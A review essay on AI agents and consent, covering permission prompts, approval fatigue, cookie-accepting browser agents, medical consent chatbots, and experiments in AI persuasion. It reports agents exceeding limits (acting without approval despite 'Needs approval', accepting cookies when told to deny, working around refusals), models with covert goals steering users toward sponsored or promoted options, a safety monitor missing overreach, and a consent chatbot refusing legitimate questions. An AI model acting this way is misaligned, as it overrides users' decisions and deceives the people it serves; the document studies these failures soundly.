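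Programmers seem to cope with permission requests by paying more attention to the riskier ones. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. Most (77%) look harder at requests to write files, delete them or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

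Reading only some requests closely makes sense if people can spot the risky ones at a glance, but an uninformative prompt makes a risky request look like any other. People may also overrate their own vigilance. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behaved. Almost half of the interviewees, who had to talk about it for half an hour or more, described partial understanding or none.

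Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may reflect only fatigue or a deadline. Some proposed systems predict what a user will allow from what she allowed before, so a week of tired approvals could become a standing permission she never meant to give. Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem with "always allow" buttons, which keep widening what an agent may do, with nothing to narrow it again.

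Refusals can also be ambiguous. One of Salerno's interviewees turned down several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued the task in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. "No" might mean only that the agent must not open a particular file, or that it should abandon any approach that needs the file's contents. Most people who press "Deny" mean one of these, but the button doesn't record which.

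### Rules written in advance

One way to interrupt people less is to let them decide beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the agent's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

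One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven unrequested ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Design | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
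|---|---|---|---|
| User decides on every action | 34 | 18 | 142 of 238 (60%) |
| Model flags actions, user decides | 44 | 10 | 166 of 308 (54%) |
| User writes rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 97 of 245 (40%) |

People who wrote rules did worst. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who decided on every action (confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked about 15 points less than the second group, but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

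The main reason is that participants rarely used the rules to make decisions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% and 46% in the other two groups. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules.

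Selection explains some of this, because people who chose "never" for private data saw no prompts about it, which left the more permissive participants to answer those that did appear. But selection can't explain why the rules group blocked less overall, since actions stopped by a "never" rule counted as blocked. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended.

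It is also debatable whether every approval of an unrequested action was a failure. Yan counted an action as overreach if the agent's tasks did not require it. But a user who reads that the agent wants to add $12 travel insurance, thinks it a good idea and says yes has probably authorized it, no matter who proposed it. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and few of them would call that a mistake. Letting it read private messages is more worrying, although no real messages were involved.

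As the first two rows of the table show, people who used the model's filter blocked no more of the unrequested actions than people who saw every prompt, even though the filter removed eight harmless prompts out of 18. The session took about 11 minutes, so people may not have had time to tire. Still, the result suggests that cutting the number of prompts is not enough to improve decisions unless the remaining ones are easier to judge.

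### Prompts that state consequences

Hossain and colleagues changed what the permission prompt contains. They begin with a case that would mislead even a careful reader. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Later the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the request doesn't show that the agent built the file from the detailed records she wanted to withhold.

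In one study, each of 80 volunteers used one of four screens to decide on 12 requests from an AI agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. The simplest screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them to state what the action would do, such as transfer a file built from the detailed records.

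| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43% | 90% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 33% | 88% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| Statement of consequences | 24% | 86% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

The d′ values, calculated from the pooled approvals, rise down the table, so people given more information were better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones and did not just refuse more often. Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. The comparison between the last two rows gives only weak evidence that also stating the consequence helps. After adjustment, the statement reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several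 steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether or not the screen stated the consequence.

Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, which would keep anyone alert. Hossain and colleagues accept that when violations are rare, as they usually are, habituation becomes the main danger. After a month, people may stop paying attention to a screen that worked in a twenty-minute study.

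A statement of consequences is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. In separate tests, the monitor detected 89% of violations. A user who has learned to trust its statements may be less likely to notice the violations it misses.

It seems clearly right that the monitor ignores the agent's own account of what it has done and works from a record of its actions. In auto mode, Anthropic similarly withholds the agent's explanations from the model that reviews its actions, because the agent might talk that model into a bad decision. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and tool results, the reviewing model got worse at catching actions that overstepped the user's instructions. A person at an approval prompt often has little information besides the agent's explanation.

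### Agents that accept cookies for the user

Browsing agents, which operate websites on a person's behalf, add to the problem because they may answer the consent screen themselves. Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Consent*, ran 24,120 trials in which agents did simple tasks on mock websites that opened with a cookie banner. With no privacy instructions, the agents accepted cookies in 84.5% of the trials in which they answered the banner. When told to deny all cookies, they still accepted them in 14.4%.

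The models varied widely around that average. When told to deny, one accepted in 1.8% of trials and another in 46.7%. All six models are now outdated, and some banners had no "decline" button, which explains part of the disobedience. The agents' choices also depended heavily on the banner's design, as people's do. Without a privacy instruction, they accepted 92% of the time on an ordinary banner and 99% when the boxes were already ticked. A banner that stressed the consequences of accepting lowered the rate to 25%, a far larger effect than any consequence statement has had on human approvers.

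Commercial products were more cautious, but most also didn't tell the user about the consent request. In late 2025, Ukani and colleagues tested eight browser agents on a shopping site whose cookie banner made accepting and refusing equally easy. Four accepted all cookies in at least one setting, in most cases only when the page's contents were hidden until they chose. Others ignored, blocked or rejected the banner. Only Google's Project Mariner told the user about the banner.

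Suppose a woman asks such an agent to find the cheapest shoes, and it accepts a website's tracking cookies. The website now has a record of her consent, though she made no decision about tracking. This may well fail the European requirement that consent be specific and informed. The record doesn't even show that a person agreed, whereas the record of her savings transfer showed that somebody holding her phone had pressed "Approve".

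An agent can still legitimately answer cookie banners for a user. If she has told it once to refuse optional cookies and knows it will do so everywhere, its refusals carry out her decision. She loses little by deciding in advance, because her answer is unlikely to vary from one shopping site to the next. Her answers about spending money or sending messages are more likely to vary, which may be why Yan's participants so often chose "ask".

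### Which decisions to put to the user

The volunteers who saw a statement of consequences took a median of 33 seconds over each decision. At that rate, deciding on every step of a 40-step errand would take 22 minutes, and most users would give up long before the end. Two such decisions would take about a minute. Developers therefore have to choose between asking about every step, which leads to quick clicks, and asking about a few that the user might understand. The second option is better for consent, but it requires another way of handling the remaining 38 steps.

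If the agent can undo a step, the user can review it afterwards. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts or discards them. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the system kept the changes from the other 3 out of the user's real files. On 112 routine tasks, it interrupted users less without lowering the success rate. These results don't show whether people read one long list of changes more carefully than thirty short prompts. An agent can't undo having read a password, so the system asks before the agent opens sensitive files.

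A second model can also review the steps, as auto mode does. In Anthropic's early tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, it might treat a vague request to tidy up as permission for an irreversible change. This is a mistake about how much the user had agreed to, like closing the woman's checking account when she had approved only the transfer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

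Automatic review also needs to be visible. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents and found that they tended either to ask constantly or to rely on automatic checks that users could barely see or control. One assistant sometimes went ahead without asking even when set to "Needs approval", and later explained that it had inferred permission from the user's request. A user can reasonably delegate small decisions to a model, but someone who chooses "Needs approval" has asked to make those decisions themselves.

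An agent should ask the user to decide when she might reasonably say no and a mistaken yes would be hard to reverse. By that standard, the woman with $10,000 in her checking account doesn't need to approve each bank website the agent visits or each rate it writes down. She should decide whether the agent moves the money and whether it gives the new bank her personal details, which the bank will still have if she changes her mind.

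She should also see the whole plan before the agent starts. Claude Code's users are much more likely to reject plans than single commands, and a plan shows the combined effect of the steps, which no individual prompt does. Her approval would cover only the plan as described, so if the new bank turned out to pay 3% instead of 4%, the agent would have to ask again.

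## AI systems that explain consent: trials, evaluations and public attitudes

Unlike a permission screen, which shows everyone the same few words, a large language model can reword a request for a particular reader and answer her questions about it. Medical researchers have been testing whether this helps people give informed consent. In *Large Language Models in Informed Consent*, a review in the journal NEJM AI, Bierer, Baker and colleagues (2026) divide the field into seven uses: glossaries, plain-language rewriting, visual aids, document formatting, translation, comprehension checks such as teach-back, and chatbots.

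Few studies have tested AI systems in a consent process. Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, searched for studies up to February 2025 and found 33, of which only five had patients or volunteers go through a consent process with an AI system. In 18 of the others, a model answered common questions from patients, and in 10 it wrote consent documents. These answers and documents were usually judged by clinicians or scored with readability formulas.

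### Rewriting the form

US rules now require research consent forms to open with a short "key information" section on why someone might or might not want to join. In *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, Shi (2025) had Mistral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, write this section for four studies at a Massachusetts medical school. Eight evaluators, all co-authors, scored the model's versions and the human originals without knowing which was which. The two did not differ significantly in accuracy, completeness or reading grade level (7.95 for the model's text, 8.38 for the human text). The model scored 91% on a checklist for "understandability", against 67% for the human writers. The widest gap was on a single item, whether the text explains how to give consent, where the model scored 100% and the human writers 0%. Most institutions' templates leave that explanation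 out of this section.

The understandability result is less impressive than it sounds, because the eight-item checklist measures whether the text states certain things, such as that the study is research, that joining is voluntary, and what it pays, but not whether readers understand them. The researchers also included the checklist in the model's instructions, while the human writers presumably followed their own template. In one study, the model left out the common discomforts of COVID-19 tests because the research protocol it worked from didn't mention them. The human-written form covered those risks better.

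A reading grade measures even less. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, the usual one in this research, is

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

"The bank can cut your rate at any time" and "The bank can't cut your rate at any time" mean opposite things, but they get the same reading grade, about first grade, because each has nine words and ten syllables. Even when the content is correct, the grade is a poor guide to what readers learn. In the March 2026 trial of forms for a stroke study, two forms written below a sixth-grade level produced average scores ten points apart.

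Simplifying a consent form can also weaken it. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* describes a Korean study of consent forms for liver surgery. A model shortened the sentences and improved two readability measures, but reviewers gave its descriptions of the risks lower ratings. None of the document studies in that review showed that patients understood more.

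Some studies have asked readers how well they thought they understood AI explanations. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reports that more than 80% of people who read GPT-4's summaries of consent forms for cancer trials said they understood the trials better. Dababneh and colleagues include a German study of radiotherapy for prostate cancer in which 94% of patients found GPT-4's answers easy to understand, although a readability formula rated the answers very difficult. Either the formula overstated the difficulty or the patients overestimated their understanding, and only a comprehension test could show which.

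### Answering questions in conversation

An early experiment with a consent chatbot did test comprehension. In *Inform the uninformed*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) built Rumi, a chatbot that is primitive by current standards. It presented the consent form for an online survey one section at a time and answered questions from a bank of over 200 prepared replies. GPT-3 supplied only alternative wordings, which the researchers checked by hand. Half of the 238 paid participants used Rumi, and the other half read the same text as an ordinary web form.

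Rumi's users scored 61% on the comprehension test, compared with 46% for those who read the form. They also spent an average of 7.75 minutes on the consent process, compared with 1.24 minutes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the conversation and how much from slowing people down. A web form that revealed one section a minute might have done nearly as well. But Rumi's users asked 449 questions, almost four each, which suggests that many of them were actively engaging with the material.

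The effects on people's relationship with the researchers are less clearly good. People who used Rumi, the researchers' chatbot, trusted the researchers more to handle their data properly (5.6 out of 7, against 4.9), although both groups had read the same account of how the data would be handled. The two groups' scores for agency and control (5.15 and 5.04) did not differ significantly, although the paper's abstract says the chatbot "promoted participants' feelings of agency".

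Rumi's users also wrote better answers in the follow-up survey. In an exploratory analysis, Xiao and colleagues attributed part of this improvement to a more equal relationship with the researcher, but found no significant contribution from better understanding of the form. The survey was simple and the stakes were low, so the result may not hold for medical trials. But it suggests that a requester who tuned a chatbot to produce good data could improve its rapport with users while neglecting its explanations.

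Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026), in *RESPECT*, describe a more recent system, built at Stanford for a low-risk study of cognitive training. When someone types a question, a classifier estimates whether the consent document contains the answer. If not, the system apologizes and refers the person to the study team. Otherwise, it finds the three most similar questions in a bank of 36 that the researchers answered in advance, and passes those answers to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, which writes the reply. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to stop a model from making things up.

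To test accuracy, the researchers reworded the 36 questions, adding misspellings and slang, and had an AI model grade how closely each reply matched the prepared answer. RESPECT scored 0.71 out of 1, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.90 when given the whole consent document. In a harder test, they removed the prepared answer to each question before asking it. RESPECT fell to 0.49, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.94. The harder test matters because real participants will ask questions that nobody prepared for.

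The case for RESPECT rests more on safety. The researchers asked it 36 legitimate questions and 100 that it should refuse because they were ambiguous, misleading, outside the document, or about whether to take part.

| System | Improper questions refused | Legitimate questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| RESPECT | 97 of 100 | 25 of 36 |
| RESPECT without its classifier | 94 of 100 | 31 of 36 |
| GPT-4o mini with the whole document | 90 of 100 | 36 of 36 |

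Giorgi and colleagues plot these two rates against each other as they make the classifier stricter or more lenient, and call the result the Refusal–Utility Curve. The area under the curve is 0.81 for RESPECT, compared with 1 for a perfect system and 0.5 for random guessing.

The classifier blocked three more improper questions, but it also blocked six legitimate answers. The system's d′, a measure of how well it tells the two kinds of question apart, was about 2.6 without the classifier and 2.4 with it. That difference means little with so few questions. The classifier made the system more cautious, but there is no sign that it made the system more discerning. Giorgi and colleagues reasonably think this caution suits risky trials, where a misleading answer could do real harm. But someone who hears "I don't know" in reply to three out of ten legitimate questions may well stop asking.

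RESPECT is also supposed to decline any question about the decision itself, such as whether joining would be a good idea, which keeps it from steering people. This refusal is also debatable if good scaffolding is part of what makes a decision autonomous, because a person who needs help weighing her own priorities gets none from RESPECT.

No prospective participants took part in this evaluation. Five research staff rated the answers, and most average ratings were above 4 out of 5. A reviewer noticed that the system avoided stating the exact payment even when asked, which is a strange omission in a tool for people deciding whether to volunteer. Giorgi and colleagues also cite a 2026 trial in which models that did well on medical tasks by themselves did not improve the decisions of members of the public who used them. Newer models would probably score higher on accuracy than GPT-4o mini, but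 they wouldn't necessarily help people make better decisions.

### Randomized trials with patients

A few trials have tested ChatGPT with patients who were about to have a procedure. The clearest result on comprehension comes from a Turkish trial published in 2023, which Dababneh and colleagues summarize. Patients awaiting coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, either had the usual conversation with a physician or asked ChatGPT their questions. The ChatGPT group understood the risks significantly better and was about equally satisfied.

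In a 2024 Canadian trial, men who consulted ChatGPT before a vasectomy appointment seemed better informed to their doctors, and their appointments were about three minutes shorter. However, a doctor's impression is weaker evidence of a patient's knowledge than a test, and the trial could not blind the doctors.

In the 2025 pilot trial *ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, Dababneh and colleagues aimed to reduce patients' anxiety and improve their understanding and satisfaction. They report that patients who used ChatGPT before a knee replacement were less anxious, both after giving consent and five days after the operation, and more satisfied with their preparation. They give no result for understanding.

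Lower anxiety is welcome, but it is ambiguous evidence about consent. ChatGPT may have answered the patients' questions, or it may have soothed worries that should have made some of them think for longer. The second explanation is plausible because, in another study in the review, ChatGPT's leaflets about pain medication had a more positive and less serious tone than the traditional ones.

### Checking what people understood

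Less is known about whether a model can detect that someone has misunderstood. Waters (2025), in *AI meets informed consent*, comments on the study of GPT-4's cancer-trial summaries, in which the model also wrote multiple-choice questions to test patients. The questions and answers agreed with human annotations more than 85% of the time. Errors occurred when the model went beyond the text of the consent form.

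That is good enough for drafting a quiz that a person will check, but not for running one unsupervised. If the answer key is wrong, a patient who understood the trial will be told that a wrong answer is right. Teach-back tests more than whether a patient can recognize the right answer, but it is harder for the model. When the gallbladder patient said that he and the surgeon would talk about a larger cut another day, the surgeon had to recognize that this sensible-sounding reply was a misunderstanding.

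Bierer and colleagues include teach-back among their seven uses, but none of the five consent-process studies that Dababneh and colleagues describe measured how well a model grades patients' explanations. Hallucination, omission and demographic bias, the main failures that the NEJM AI review discusses, could all make this grading less reliable. For example, a model might accept a vague answer in fluent English and reject a correct one from someone who is still learning the language. A text-only system would also miss the puzzled look that makes a nurse ask again. The lack of evidence on grading is probably the most important gap for an AI agent that needs permission to move someone's savings, because there is usually no person present to check the user's understanding.

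### The Consent-GPT proposal

Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Consent-GPT*, consider letting a model handle most of the consent conversation before an operation. In their example, Jane has talked to her doctor about contraception and wants to have her fallopian tubes tied. The clinic sends her a link to an app where she can ask questions at any time in the weeks before the operation. A transcript goes into her medical record, and her doctor briefly confirms her consent on the day of surgery.

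Much of the argument for the app depends on its replacing a junior doctor rather than the surgeon. Hospitals often leave the final consent conversation to juniors, sometimes on the morning of the operation. Allen and colleagues cite a survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynecology, in which nearly 90% had obtained consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. They think a model would probably do better, and that if the evidence bears this out, doctors may have a duty to use one. The argument does not apply where the law forbids any delegation of the consent process. Pennsylvania's supreme court, for instance, ruled against a neurosurgeon who had left part of the process to an assistant.

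Models make mistakes. Allen and colleagues reply that junior doctors do too, and that a transcript at least lets someone find and correct the mistake. This is a good reply, but a junior doctor's misconception affects only her own patients, while a model's could affect everyone who uses the app until somebody notices. In a small example from the paper's own demonstration, the model's opening explanation lists six risks of the operation but not the pain afterwards, and Jane later complains that it never told her.

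Responsibility is a harder problem. A junior doctor who reaches the limits of her knowledge can fetch a senior colleague, and she shares the blame if she doesn't. A model can't be blamed, and Allen and colleagues doubt that it could judge its own limits. They would keep the treating physician responsible and make developers share liability for flaws in the software. But a surgeon who has to read every transcript may not save any time, and Allen and colleagues accept that this needs study. In a 2024 paper on research consent, they suggest auditing a random sample of transcripts, having the model flag people who seem confused, and compensating those it harms without requiring them to prove fault. Random audits would catch a mistake that the model makes often but would do little for a patient whose transcript nobody read.

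Some patients may not trust an algorithm, or may miss talking to a person. Allen and colleagues point to early studies in which users were satisfied, and they find the models' replies strikingly empathetic. But an empathetic tone also carries a risk in a consent conversation, because a patient may trust warm answers more than their accuracy justifies.

Finally, patients might click through the app without paying attention. Allen and colleagues think that simpler answers, attention checks and follow-up questions could easily deal with this. That seems too optimistic, given how readily people approve dangerous commands from coding agents. An attention check only shows that someone was paying attention when it appeared, and regular users soon learn to recognize it. Conversation may hold attention better than a form, as Rumi's users suggest, but they were paid participants using Rumi for the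 first time.

### What the public thinks of it

In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) asked 376 UK adults about a patient called Robin, who needs gallbladder surgery. Everyone read the same consent conversation, written by GPT-4. One group learned that Robin was talking with the treating surgeon, another with a junior doctor, and the third with Consent-GPT. In all three versions, the surgeon remained in charge of the operation and Robin signed the consent form.

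| | Treating surgeon | Junior doctor | Consent-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the consent was valid | 98% | 96% | 88% |
| Strongly agreed | 86% | 89% | 63% |
| Would be satisfied with the process | 97% | 93% | 60% |
| Suing justified if Robin was warned of the complication (median, 0 to 100) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Suing justified if Robin was not warned (median, 0 to 100) | 75 | 71 | 81 |

Most people accepted Consent-GPT as a way of getting valid consent, but many would not have been satisfied with it. The gap between 88% for validity and 60% for satisfaction shows that the two should not be treated as the same thing. Whether the adviser had mentioned the complication affected people's views on lawsuits much more than who or what the adviser was. People were somewhat more likely to call a lawsuit justified when an AI system had handled the consent, but failing to warn Robin made about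 the same difference in every group.

The transcripts were identical, but Robin could use Consent-GPT for two weeks and had only ten minutes with either doctor, on the morning of the operation. Allen and colleagues chose this difference for realism. It should have favored the app, so respondents' reluctance to accept an AI system may be stronger than the figures show. The sample also included nobody over 60, although older people have many operations. Attitudes may change quickly as people get used to AI. In November 2024, respondents rated their trust in medical AI at 4.1 out of 10, compared with 8.4 for their doctors.

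A high validity rating is also weaker support than it appears. Earlier research that Allen and colleagues cite found that laypeople care more about whether a person can make an autonomous decision than about whether she is well informed. Respondents could therefore call Robin's consent valid without thinking Robin had understood much.

### Whether the person chose freely

In the Consent-GPT demonstration, Jane says the operation sounds invasive and risky, but she doesn't want to upset her partner. The model tells her that the decision should be primarily about her and suggests talking to her partner, her doctor or a counselor. This is a good answer, but the proposal includes no assessment of whether Jane is acting freely, beyond the kind of question a junior doctor would ask about whether she is willing to go ahead. Any further assessment depends on the surgeon noticing her remark in the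 transcript.

The model's reply would get full marks on an accuracy test whether or not Jane's partner kept pressing her. The test would also miss pressure from the app itself, because if Consent-GPT reminded her every evening that she hadn't signed, each message could be true. RESPECT's refusal tests come closer to detecting pressure because they penalize answers about whether to join, but a system can pass them and still describe the benefits more warmly than the risks.

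A comprehension trial would show whether Jane knows that the operation is permanent, but not whether she is giving in to someone. Xiao and colleagues asked people about agency and control, but such questions can't detect influence that people don't notice. Only two of Rumi's users explicitly declined to join, too few to show whether Rumi affected anyone's decision.

The attitude survey is not much help either, because respondents judged somebody else's consent, read from the start that Robin wanted the operation, and never had to consider a patient under pressure.

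These gaps matter because those asking for consent have reasons to exploit them. In their 2024 paper, Allen and colleagues imagine a drug company that programs a chatbot to subtly push people into joining a trial, and they cite a call for an immediate ban on using language models to seek research consent. A ban seems premature while it is unclear how strongly such systems sway people's decisions. To find out, researchers would have to record what each person wants beforehand, then compare a chatbot instructed to inform people with one instructed to recruit them.

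## Experiments in which AI tries to change people's decisions

A shopping experiment comes close to comparing an assistant that informs people with one that tries to persuade them, although they were only choosing an e-book. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 US readers of e-books to pick one from a catalog of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to an assistant running on one of five leading models of early 2026. Software had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so on average these suited the reader no better than the other books on the screen.

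| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that listed them first and described every book neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade without letting it show | 40.7% | 9.5% |

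The detection score is the share of sponsored books among those a person named as promoted. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

The neutral and persuasive assistants used the same screen and put sponsored books in the same place. Only their instructions differed. With the neutral assistant, 26.8% of readers chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% with the persuasive one, so about a third of the persuasive assistant's users chose a sponsored book because of what it wrote. Only 22.3% of its users reported noticing any bias.

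The assistants in these conversations often exaggerated but rarely made things up. They praised sponsored books lavishly, but the best predictor of a reader choosing a sponsored book was how the assistants treated the other books, which they described with many caveats or in a few flat words. Salvi and colleagues did not assign these tactics at random, so some of the association may reflect readers who were easy to persuade anyway. If the tactics did matter, a check for false statements would miss much of the influence.

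The "Sponsored" labels made little difference. The share of readers who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which could be chance. The data are also compatible with a real reduction of up to about 12 points, but even that would have left about half of the readers with a sponsored book. The comparison is less certain because the two groups took part three weeks apart. Even when a label shows readers which book somebody paid to promote, they can't tell from it what the assistant failed to mention about the others.

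### Whether people wanted the book they kept

After choosing, people could keep the book or take $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ reliably. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasive assistants genuinely convinced people, because people who had agreed only superficially would have taken the money more often.

This clever test is too coarse to support that conclusion. Suppose a reader would have valued her own choice at $5 and values the sponsored book at $2. She keeps the book either way, so the test doesn't register the $3 she has lost. The offer also came after the assistant had promoted the book. Marteau's measure of informed choice has the same weakness.

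The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive assistant, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Only about a third had kept the book at first, so the 5-point drop is a net loss of roughly one in seven of them. The rest still preferred the book to a dollar when they knew how they had come to choose it, which is better evidence of a real preference than the first offer was. But it doesn't show that they would have picked that book with a neutral assistant. Offering to swap it for the neutral assistant's suggestion would have tested that directly.

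### Advice that seems to fit the person

Personal details can make arbitrary advice more persuasive. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 US investors ranked three drug-company stocks that were about equally attractive, discussed them with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. Before each conversation, software assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to defend, regardless of the investor's views or needs.

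For half of the investors, the AI tied every reply to facts about them, such as their job, age, income or household. It might connect a company's steady sales to someone's wish to own things that last. The evidence about the companies stayed the same. Of the investors who got these personal arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. They moved an average of 1.48 toward the AI's ranking, compared with 0.98 for the others, on a scale where 4 is the greatest distance between two rankings. Matching the AI's tone to the investor's personality had no reliable effect.

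Investors who got the personal arguments said they felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as noticeably more correct, intelligent or trustworthy. A company that monitored only those ratings would have missed the change in their decisions. However, people's stated likelihood of investing in the stock the AI promoted rose by about the same amount with or without the personal details, which suggests that the details mainly changed the order of options that were nearly tied.

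Tailoring did little in a UK experiment on political opinions with more than 42,000 participants, which Simon (2026) discusses in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. This may be partly because people usually have firmer views on politics than on three anonymous drug companies.

Under *Montgomery*, what a doctor must disclose depends partly on the individual patient's concerns. In the stock experiment, personal facts affected only the wording, because software had already set the recommendation. A user would have trouble telling such a message from good advice, since both mention her rent and her plans. An auditor could change the personal facts and check whether the recommendation ever changes.

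### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

The largest experiment on the subject suggests that training models not to use manipulative tactics would not be enough to prevent this kind of steering. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind report nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. A third read cards that favored one side. The others talked with the model, which had a covert goal of moving them toward one option. The researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative tactics in half of those conversations, and not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation in the rest.

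The researchers measured propensity and efficacy, which people often confuse. Propensity is how often the model tries to manipulate, defined as the share of responses that contain at least one of eight cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, or attacks on another group. Efficacy is how often people change their beliefs or actions, compared with those who read the cards. A model could have high propensity and low efficacy if, for example, its appeals to guilt only annoyed people.

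In the policy conversations, 30.3% of responses contained manipulative cues when the model was instructed to use them, and 8.8% did when it had only the covert goal. The two conditions differed much less in how many people changed sides.

| People who ended up on the promoted side, of those who began on the other | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
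| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

For policy, instructions to manipulate more than tripled the share of responses with cues, but the difference between 46% and 49% is small enough that it could be due to chance. One likely reason is that the model argued for one side in both versions, and ordinary one-sided argument may have accounted for most of the effect. People changed their minds less often in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in those that maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may, for example, have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting.

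Measurement error may also weaken the link. A second AI model counted the cues and agreed with people's judgments only 57% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult cases. None of the eight cues covers leaving out an important fact, so an agent that never mentioned that a 4% rate falls to 1% after six months could score perfectly.

Manipulative instructions did make a difference in the conversations about health. As the table shows, 55% of people switched supplements when the model had these instructions, compared with 41% when it didn't. Akbulut and colleagues validated the count of cues only for policy, so nobody knows whether the model used more of them in the health conversations. Propensity is still worth measuring, because a guilt trip wrongs someone even if it fails. But a developer can't infer from a low count that users are deciding freely.

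One health result went in the opposite direction. Among people who already leaned toward the promoted supplement, 58% became much more convinced after reading the cards, but only 50% did after talking to a model that had been given just a covert goal. Akbulut and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.73, which is the odds with the model (300 to 300, or 1) divided by the odds with the cards (315 to 231, or about 1.36).

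The health cards looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, while participants found the model repetitive and poorly informed about health. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model stick rigidly to its instructions. The result therefore doesn't establish that people resist AI when their health is involved, but it does show that a conversation isn't always more persuasive than a page of text.

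The cards were also one-sided, so the study may understate how far the model moved people from the views they would have formed with balanced information. The study also counts legitimate persuasion as efficacy, because its data don't distinguish someone who switches funds after hearing a good argument from someone who switches out of fear. Effects on spending were weaker than effects on belief. About 60% of people who talked with the model about investments staked a small bonus on their chosen fund, against 52% of those who read the cards, but spending on policy or health did not differ reliably between the groups. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a test in one country may not predict results in another.

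A smaller experiment supports the view that the goal matters more than the tactics. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compared three agents in 233 people's hypothetical decisions about purchases and emotional problems. One agent tried to help, one had a hidden incentive to promote a worse option, and one had the same incentive and also used established psychological tactics. For purchases, the odds that people rated the promoted option above the best one were 5.24 times as high with the hidden incentive alone as with the helpful agent, and 7.96 times as high with the tactics added. If 20% of people had made this mistake with the helpful agent, an odds ratio of 5.24 would mean that about 57% made it with the agent that had only the hidden incentive. For emotional problems, the ratios were 5.52 and 5.71. The tactics gave no clear overall advantage. Because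 the sample was small and the choices had no real consequences, the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

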